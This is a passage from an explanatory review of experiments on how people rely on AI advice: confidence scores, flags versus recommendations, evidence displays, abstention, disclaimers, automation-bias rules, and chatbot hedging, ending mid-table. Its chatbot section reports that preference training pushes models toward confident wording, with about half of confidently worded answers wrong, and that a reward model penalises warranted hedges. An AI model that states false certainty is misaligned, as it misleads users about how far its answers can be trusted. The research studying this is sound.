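It did lower trust. People warned about either kind of miscalibration trusted the AI's predictions less than people in the first experiment had, although the predictions were equally accurate. This makes some sense for the overconfident AI. For the underconfident one it is backwards, because someone who learns that an AI is right more often than its scores suggest should follow it more. People seem to have treated bad scores as a sign of a bad system. (The comparison is between two separate experiments, and the second added feedback as well as a warning, so the drop in trust might have other causes.)

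### Confident and wrong

In the city task, the distorted scores were too high or too low on average. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested a more extreme distortion. In that study, 184 people attempted 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was a script that answered half the puzzles correctly.

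On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the answer, high for a right answer and low for a wrong one. On seven, the labels were reversed. The other five were labelled "medium". People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones.

The matching labels, which Fregosi and colleagues call "well-calibrated", were far more informative than ordinary calibrated scores. If a calibrated AI marks 100 answers as 80% sure, about 20 of them are wrong, and the score doesn't show which. The matching labels were high for every right answer and low for every wrong one, so they identified each error, much as SAM's rising voice did. The 20-point difference therefore doesn't show how much a real system could gain from better calibration.

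Each person in the experiment saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together, from what appeared to be a single system, so the experiment did not compare a good AI with a bad one. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low confidence label, the label matched whether the AI's answer was right on eight. That is only slightly better than chance, but people still followed the labels. People who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it when the AI gave the right one with low confidence, and usually switched when the AI gave it with high confidence. High confidence also made people more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong one.

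People rated the AI's help as more useful when its confidence was high (2.48 out of 4) than when it was low (1.87). They also rated it slightly higher on puzzles with matching labels (2.21) than on those with misleading ones (2.09). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the label didn't fit. But the two sets of puzzles may have had different shares of high labels, which alone could produce a gap that small. The sets also contained different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so part of the difference in accuracy could come from the puzzles themselves.

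### Does confidence pass for competence?

In 2004 the psychologists Price and Stone published evidence for a "confidence heuristic", in which people take an adviser's confidence as a sign of competence. This is reasonable when people who know more are also more confident, but it fails with advisers whose confidence has little to do with their accuracy, including many machine-learning systems.

The heuristic could apply to both answers and systems. People may think that a confident answer is more likely to be right than a hesitant one from the same system. They may also think that a generally confident system is better than one that is not. The puzzle experiment supports only the first of these, because everyone used the same AI.

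The city experiment tested the second and found little support for the heuristic. Capability ratings were not significantly higher among people whose AI was 80% sure on average than among those whose AI was 60% sure. The 80% group did take the AI's advice far more often, as they would if they read each score as the chance that the answer was right. However, each person saw only one AI, and might have considered 80% high or 60% low only if they had another AI to compare it with.

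In *Are you sure about that?*, a study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025) had each participant classify images with several models that differed in accuracy and confidence. In most cases, participants trusted models less, and rated them as less trustworthy, when the models had high confidence but low accuracy. They also performed worse with those models and took longer to decide.

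High confidence doesn't reliably increase trust in a system, and it can reduce trust when people can see that it is unjustified, for example by comparing several models or getting feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found that people who were told after each case whether the AI had been right could correct for scores that were consistently too high or too low within 50 cases.

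### Why some scores helped and others did not

A confidence score can improve decisions only if it separates cases where people should follow the AI from cases where they should not. The confidence graph in McGuirl and Sarter's icing study did this, since low-confidence advice was usually wrong. The scores in the income task did not, because even the AI's lowest-confidence answers were more accurate than people's own. This explains more of the conflicting results than differences in how much people trusted the systems.

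Exaggerated scores can make up for excessive caution, though they don't help people tell good advice from bad. Exaggeration worked when the advice was much better than people's own judgment, but failed when the two were close.

Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead, because it measures the AI's accuracy across all cases with that score, while people need it only when they disagree with the AI. Suppose an AI is 80% sure of each of its answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and gets about 80 right. A person working alone also gets about 80 right, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. The two will disagree on about 32 questions, 16 where only the AI is right and 16 where only the person is. The AI is therefore right on half of these questions, though its score is still 80%. A person who trusted the score and accepted the AI's answer whenever they disagreed would still get about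 80 questions right, the same as working alone.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced quiz players teamed up with AI agents built on current language models. The players answered first, then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and settled on a final answer. When the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's confidence predicted who was right little better than chance. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and the players correctly said nitrogen. One agent agreed with 87% confidence and the other said carbon with 93% confidence, and the team kept its answer.

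## AI that gives evidence, recommends or declines to answer (2021 to 2026)

The quiz players had to judge confidence scores because the AI agents had already answered. An AI can also show evidence without an answer, or decline to answer in some cases. In the 2020s, researchers working with machine-learning systems returned to the question aviation psychologists had asked about status and command displays. Several again favored facts over instructions, but some of their experiments used only correct advice, and others did not directly compare facts with instructions.

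### A flag or a recommendation

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) had 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

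One group had no AI. The others got advice from a language model, which the researchers had trained either to treat all the men alike or to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some participants got this advice as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag when the model had identified a risk of violence, and no flag when it would have recommended medical help.

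This comparison is cleaner than the icing study's because both versions were based on the same output and the instructions told participants what a risk of violence implied. The table shows how the man's identity changed the odds that participants would call the police. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If participants called the police for 40% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 51% of Black men.

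| | No AI | Biased recommendations | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: Black or white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others: Black or white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others: Muslim or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. Adam and colleagues concluded that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment.

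But flags did this mostly by having little influence. When the biased model recommended calling the police, the odds of calling them were multiplied by 2.82 among clinicians and 3.82 among other participants. Its flags had no detectable effect on either group. The unbiased model's recommendations multiplied the odds by 2.74 for clinicians and 2.87 for the others. Its flags multiplied them by only 1.57 for clinicians and 1.18 for the others, and the latter effect was not statistically significant. A hospital that replaced a good model's recommendations with flags might lose much of the model's benefit.

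The clinicians followed the unbiased flags more than the biased ones, which could mean that they noticed something wrong. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged too many calls to be believable. Based on the published intervals, the difference was at the edge of statistical significance. The calls had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show how often people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. The main analysis did not cover trust.

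### Reasons without an answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested an AI that, unlike one that flags violence, gave a reason and left the conclusion to the person. Participants decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat, with help from a simulated "Meal Assistant". Its explanations were short facts, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat.

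In Gajos and Mamykina's first experiment, an AI assistant gave 251 people a meal recommendation and an explanation together. In the second, 268 people chose a meal before they saw both. In the third, 221 people saw only the explanation, and the researchers repeated this version with another 300. All three kinds of help improved people's choices. The researchers later tested whether people had also learned the fact in the explanation by asking a new question that depended on it. People learned the fact only when the assistant had left out the recommendation.

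Gajos and Mamykina think people had to process the explanation to reach an answer, whereas a recommendation let them skip it. They cite similar research on navigation aids, in which people found their way equally well with or without arrows showing where to turn, but learned more about the route without the arrows.

The Meal Assistant was always right, although participants had read that it sometimes made mistakes. The experiments therefore did not test whether people catch an AI's errors. A person who relies on a false fact about avocados will choose the wrong meal even if the AI recommends nothing. Each experiment also tested only one kind of AI help, so the comparison between explanations and recommendations is indirect.

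In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) turned the idea into a general proposal called evaluative AI. He compares two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives you a recommendation and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise.

Given a photograph of a mole, a system like Bluster would recommend a biopsy and list the signs of cancer. With a system like Prudence, the doctor could propose melanoma and see the evidence for and against it, then do the same for a harmless mole. Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option. He adds that experts usually think of a few likely options by intuition and then test them, so a tool should help with the testing. He intends evaluative AI for infrequent, fairly serious decisions that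 leave the operator time to explore.

When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but this is weak evidence about what operators want while working. Miller also describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and others that tested ways of forcing people to think, such as having them decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. These measures slightly reduced over-reliance, but people liked the versions that used them least. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer simple recommendations.

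Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using a measure called the weight of evidence. In its standard form, the weight that a finding e gives to a hypothesis h is

weight = ln( P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false) )

In an invented example, 60% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles have an irregular border, so an irregular border has a weight of ln(3), or about +1.1. In the same example, 30% of melanomas and 80% of harmless moles stay the same size for a year, so a lack of growth has a weight of about −1.0. If the findings are independent, their weights add up, and here they nearly cancel out, which a recommendation alone would not show.

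Le and colleagues found that people made more accurate decisions with this kind of evidence than with recommendations, and relied on the AI less. But they also rejected correct conclusions slightly more often. Those extra rejections may be acceptable if people also catch enough errors, as the higher accuracy suggests they did.

### Decisions against the clock

Doctors in an emergency have little time to explore hypotheses. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians on 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. Participants listened to a report of about 90 seconds on each case and had to decide on treatment no later than 30 seconds after it ended. For each case, the researchers analysed the decisions on whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed brain surgery.

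For three cases, participants had no AI support. For another three, a screen collected the findings as they came up in the report and highlighted abnormal ones. For the other six, the same screen also showed estimated risks and two recommendations after the report ended. Each person was due to see 12 recommendations, nine of which were correct.

The researchers excluded one participant who had technical problems, which left 816 decisions. Clinicians settled on most of their final answers while the report was still playing. The table compares the accuracy of those answers with that of answers they chose afterwards.

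| Support | Chosen during the report | Chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Compared with no support, information with recommendations raised the odds of a right decision by a factor of 1.80 (p = .01). Information alone raised them by a factor of 1.26, which was not significant (p = .33). The difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either (ratio 1.44, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14, p = .15), so it isn't clear that adding recommendations helped more than information alone.

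If clinicians got 60% of decisions right with information alone, that interval would put their accuracy with added recommendations between 59% and 76%, so recommendations might help a great deal or not at all. The experiment had twice as many cases with recommendations as with information alone, which made it easier to detect a benefit from recommendations.

The timing of the decisions is another reason to doubt the recommendation condition's advantage, some of which may be chance. In 134 of the 408 decisions in that condition, participants moved on before any recommendation appeared, having seen the same kind of screen as in the information condition. Yet the answers participants chose during the report were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% in the information condition. Recommendations could widen this gap by making people revise wrong answers later, but that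 happened too rarely to explain all of it.

Clinicians who had already answered seldom changed their minds. In 66 cases, a correct recommendation appeared after they had chosen a wrong answer, and they corrected it in 15 (23%). In 31 cases, a wrong recommendation appeared after they had chosen the right answer, and they abandoned it in two. In the 12 cases where they first answered after seeing a wrong recommendation, they were right in six. Showing recommendations late may have limited both the harm from wrong ones and the benefit from correct ones.

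Mastrianni and colleagues asked participants which kind of support they preferred, but did not use a trust scale. Participants significantly preferred information with recommendations to no support. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, while 12 had ignored them. One emergency physician said that even a wrong recommendation was useful because it "forces me to stop and think". A surgeon did not trust the system because nobody had explained how it was trained. Others worried that colleagues or courts might blame them for going against the system.

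Miller's proposal doesn't conflict with these results, because he excluded decisions made in a hurry. Bragg and colleagues had likewise suggested that commands suit pilots who must react immediately.

### Evidence beside the answer

Designers can also show evidence next to a conclusion and let people check it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people each assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI judged each claim true or false, stated its certainty, and was wrong half the time. Some participants also got a written explanation of its verdict, and others got an explanation of its uncertainty. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its answer on.

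In early trials, some people read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, rather than judge whether the claim was true.

| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |

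The differences between the groups were not significant. If using a verdict counts as accepting it, participants' sensitivity was about 1.0 in all three groups. The explanations may have made people slightly more or less willing to agree, but did not help them tell correct verdicts from wrong ones or significantly change their trust ratings.

Explanations led participants to read less. Only 55% to 57% of those given an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without one. This apparently did no harm in this study, perhaps because one document was often enough. Reading less could matter more in work where an explanation can leave out something important.

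People who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often (r = .43) and said they used the evidence less (r = −.29). However, Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations between trust and use of the verdicts within each of the three groups. These are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation because the groups did not differ significantly in either trust or use, which makes the overall correlation less reliable than it appears.

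Participants said they relied on the documents more than on anything else. But everyone had access to them, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. Participants also opened the documents far more often than people usually click on links in chatbot answers, probably because the documents were on the same page.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and implied answers

A simpler approach is to keep the recommendation and make people more careful with it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of doing this on 400 people. Each person answered two difficult reasoning questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. About half of the advice on the reasoning questions was deliberately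 wrong.

One group saw plain advice with an explanation. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw highlights on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw either an argument that supported an answer without naming it or a calculation of the number of beans, with the last step left out.

The table covers the reasoning questions on which people's first answers differed from the advice. The d′ values follow from the two published rates.

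| Advice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Implied, not stated | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced reliance on correct advice, though not significantly. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two (p = .04).

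It is surprising that a one-sentence disclaimer did best, and there are reasons to doubt the result. The researchers tested this ratio 12 times across the two tasks, so one result at that significance level could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed similar research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they describe, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnoses. People may also stop noticing a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

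When people estimated the number of beans, they followed helpful advice 67% of the time if the AI implied its answer and 91% if it stated the number, counting any move towards the AI's number as following it. They resisted unhelpful advice 43% of the time when the answer was implied and 15% when it was stated. Sensitivity was about 0.3 in both cases. Many people may not have bothered to finish the calculation when the answer was only implied.

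Bo and colleagues asked whether the advice seemed accurate and helpful, but did not use a full trust scale. All three changes made the advice seem less helpful. Only highlighting made it seem less accurate, although the underlying advice was the same. One problem with highlighting is that a word can be red because the model could have phrased the same fact in several ways, so red need not mark a doubtful claim.

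Giving people more to check can work better than urging them to be careful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues gave groups of 20 people law school admission questions with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 63% of its correct answers and found the right answer in 28% of the cases where it was wrong. For people who also saw its explanation, these figures were 89% and 48%.

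The same approach did not work on visual puzzles. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a written explanation found the right answer only 16% of the time, the lowest rate of any group, though the groups did not differ significantly. A written explanation of a visual pattern may be harder to check than an argument about a short text, which readers can compare with the text itself. Rated trust did not differ significantly between the groups in either task, although on the visual puzzles Cohen and colleagues collected trust ratings only from people who had seen more than the AI's answer.

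### AI that sometimes stays silent

An AI can also abstain, giving no advice on some cases. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how abstaining affects people's response to the advice they do get. Their analysis covers 455 people who made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three bad ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

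The AI gave one group advice on every decision. The other group read that it would give advice only when this was likely to help, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available". The researchers picked those two decisions at random so that people would react to the lack of advice, not to a pattern in its timing. They compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

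| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Highest (115 people) | 38% | 53% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73% | 68% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between people with high and lower self-rated expertise. The average effect across everyone was close to zero because a small drop in the larger group cancelled out the rise in the smaller one. Accuracy on the first answers did not predict who responded well to abstention, so the response apparently depended on how expert people thought they were.

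Self-rated experts also found the task less mentally tiring when the AI sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that this was because they had less advice to evaluate. But they estimate that lower mental fatigue increased acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a difference of 15.

Another possible explanation is that self-rated experts in one group tired of needless corrections. Where the AI abstained for the other group, it told this group to choose the alternative good option, even if they had already picked a good one. The researchers found no sign that people who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they had few self-rated experts to test this with.

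Abstention did not significantly change how much confidence self-rated experts had in the AI's recommendations, relative to other people. The experiment couldn't test whether abstention changed reliance on wrong advice, because all the advice was correct. A real system would also abstain for a reason, often because a case is hard, which would leave operators without advice on the cases where they most need help.

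### Rules on automation bias

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of this bias, particularly if the system provides "information or recommendations" for human decisions, and to disregard or override the output.

The Act thus applies the same duty to status and command displays. This fits Manzey and colleagues' finding that a wrong diagnosis can mislead people even without an instruction. But awareness of the bias is a modest remedy, since Skitka's training about it reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

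*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment to the EU AI Act postponed companies' duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, including systems that classify emergency calls or dispatch police and ambulances. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

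Under a 2016 US statute, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. In its 2022 guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the US Food and Drug Administration interpreted this exemption narrowly. It reasoned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer than when it offers several options, and generally treated single-answer software as a device.

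The agency relaxed this position when it revised the guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions is still not exempt, because a professional may have no time to review its reasoning. Software giving the transfusion advice in Mastrianni's experiment would therefore probably count as a device. Software that analyses photographs of moles probably would too, because the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images.

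## How chatbots put certainty into words (2023 to 2026)

Chatbots can express certainty in ordinary sentences as well as through labels or percentages. If someone asks for the capital of Mauritania, a chatbot might answer "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott". Phrases that weaken a claim, such as "I'm not sure", are called hedges. All three replies give the same answer, so the difference in wording helps an operator only if the chatbot is right more often when it sounds more certain.

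### Where the wording comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one of the most likely. Researchers can use these probabilities as a confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. If C had the highest probability, at 46%, the model's answer was C and its confidence was 46%. For questions without answer choices, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false".

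Users normally see only the chatbot's sentences. A phrase like "I'm certain" is itself a string of likely tokens, so it can appear even when the probability of C is not high.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the wording may be too confident. First, once a model has written "The answer is C", the most likely continuation may be text that supports C. Second, developers train chatbots on human preferences. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. If people prefer confident answers, the chatbot will tend to produce them.

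In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found evidence for the second explanation. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without preference training produced more hedges than expressions of certainty, while models with it produced fewer. The researchers also had a public reward model score openings such as "I think it's" as replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

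Developers usually train a reward model so that a gap g between two answers' scores means people would prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^−g). The gap of 5.89 between plain openings and hedges would mean that people almost always prefer the plain one. The people whose choices trained this reward model were far less one-sided, with hedges appearing in 5.02% of the answers they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so people seem to have disliked hedging more than they liked assurance.

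People may have rejected some hedged answers because the answers were wrong, so even this small difference may not reflect a dislike of hedges. But a reward model that learns this pattern can penalise a hedge even when the hedge is warranted.

The model's internal probability isn't always a good guide either. In a puzzle task that Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) describe in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, GPT-4.1's internal probability for the pieces it chose averaged 97%, but only 53% of them were right. When the researchers separately asked it to give each piece a probability, the average for the chosen pieces was 55%. Asking for a number doesn't always work this well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were.

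### What readers make of an assured answer

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues put 284 exam questions to nine models, all long since superseded, including GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. Without special instructions, only 5% of the answers contained a hedge or an expression of certainty. When the researchers asked for reasoning or a level of certainty, 20% of the answers contained an expression of certainty and 14% a hedge. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32%. The wording therefore gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but almost half of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong.

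The researchers then showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin. People chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that expressed certainty, about 10% of those with a hedge, and nearly 90% of those with neither. A chatbot that doesn't say how certain it is may therefore come across as certain.

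Other participants played 50 rounds with feedback, earning a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. In one version, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but confidently worded. People relied on 81% of the confident answers in these rounds, although only 66% were right. Zhou and colleagues call this over-reliance, but someone who couldn't tell which confident answers were right would have scored best by relying on all of them.

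The early errors led to worse choices later. In the remaining rounds, when the wording matched the answers, these people chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 98% for people whose Marvin had started with five hedged right answers. Each version had only 25 participants. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring fifth, so the scores are probably higher than typical users would achieve.

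Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' beliefs with the models' own probabilities. In their first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones using the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

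| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers' estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, these figures correspond to a sensitivity, d′, of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. The models' probabilities contained useful information about errors, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

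Readers also overestimated how often the answers were right. This may be partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers spread the questions fairly evenly across levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and readers had no way to know that the set was unusually hard. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

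In a second experiment, 179 people saw responses in which the researchers had varied the model's stated certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

With all three models, people rated an answer as more likely to be right when its wording was more assured. Longer explanations also raised their ratings, but for right and wrong answers alike. The AUC for telling the two apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference well within chance. A designer could therefore make a chatbot seem more accurate just by having it write more.

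The researchers estimated what would happen if wording followed the model's probability by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as "not sure" with a low probability. In this subset, readers' beliefs were closer to the models' actual accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since nobody used a chatbot whose wording followed its probability throughout. People who did might come to read its phrases differently.

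Even in the simulation, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They had given the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing which answers were doubtful was little use to people who had no better answers of their own. They weren't allowed to look anything up, which a doubtful answer should prompt an ordinary user to do.

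### Labels, percentages and sources in a chat window

Greta Warren, who led the experiment on fact-checking documents, also studied ways to show certainty outside the text of an answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. All participants were in the United States and used AI at least monthly.

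All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confident" meant. If a chatbot marked a list of ten tips as "85% confident", some would take this as an 85% chance that the answer is right. Others would expect 85% of the list to be accurate, or 85% of it to come from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated percentage can mislead someone who doesn't read it as the chance that the answer is right.

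In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 77% said so for legal matters. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

For the experiment, each person studied a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. It explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong, for example recommending daily watering for the plant. The screenshots also differed in what they showed with the answer:

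- nothing
- a label of high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree"

Participants rated their trust in the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated their trust again.

At first, the type of indicator explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. Labels and source icons produced more trust than percentages, by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively. No type of indicator produced significantly more or less trust than showing none. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but percentages received the lowest trust ratings in the experiment.

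These comparisons may understate the indicators' effect because they combine the high- and low-confidence versions. If "high" labels raised trust and "low" labels lowered it, the two effects could cancel out. When the researchers compared the two levels, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right answers scored 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so the confidence level affected people's judgment about as much as correctness did, even though the two were unrelated.

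Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. This is unsurprising, since the indicator could add no information by then. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 standard deviations to 1.94.

Warren and colleagues also found that trust fell further after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, by an average of 0.57 points compared with 0.41. They recommend cautious indicators because people seem to punish confident errors especially hard. But people who had seen high confidence may have started with more trust to lose. The experiment measured only ratings, each based on one screenshot, so it doesn't show whether any of these designs changes what people do with an answer.

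### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, measured both trust and behavior. In September 2023 they had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered four of the eight questions correctly. The first of these groups saw no hedges, the second saw half the answers begin with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the third saw half begin with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

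| | No hedges | First-person | Impersonal | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Right answers | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Desire to use the system (out of 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

The first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges on all four measures, while the impersonal group did not differ significantly from it on any. But the two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their desire to use the system, so the evidence for first-person wording is weaker than the first comparison suggests. Neither kind of hedge changed how trustworthy or human-like people thought the system was.

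People explained the first-person and impersonal hedges differently. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the uncertainty to the system's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear" can sound like a remark about medicine, which gives people less reason to doubt the AI.

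The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers therefore shows the effect of uninformative hedges. The d′ values in the table can be calculated from the published rates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 89% | 33% | 0.76 |
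| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92% | 44% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 52% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 95% | 33% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 48% | 0.91 |

Within each group, a hedge made people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, and didn't clearly help them tell the two apart. The difference between the groups was larger. People who saw some hedges seem to have judged even the unhedged answers better than people who saw none did. Perhaps the hedges reminded them that the system could be wrong, so they checked more. But this analysis was exploratory, and with only eight questions the rates are uncertain by several percentage points.

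The hedges paid off partly because the AI was so unreliable. A first-person hedge cost about 3 right decisions per 100 right answers and saved about 8 per 100 wrong ones. If those rates held for a better system, random first-person hedges would do more harm than good once it was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the limit would be about 57%. (These sums leave out any benefit to the unhedged answers.)

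### Hedging the right answers

Hedging can do more than lower acceptance if the AI hedges mainly when it is wrong. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, who read recorded exchanges between a human and GPT-4.1. The human could see a target pattern and told the AI which puzzle piece to place, but couldn't see the AI's board. The AI often just repeated the instruction back, and it placed the right piece only 36% of the time in the exchanges the study used. Participants took the human's role and chose whether to accept each placement.

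| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 0.02 |
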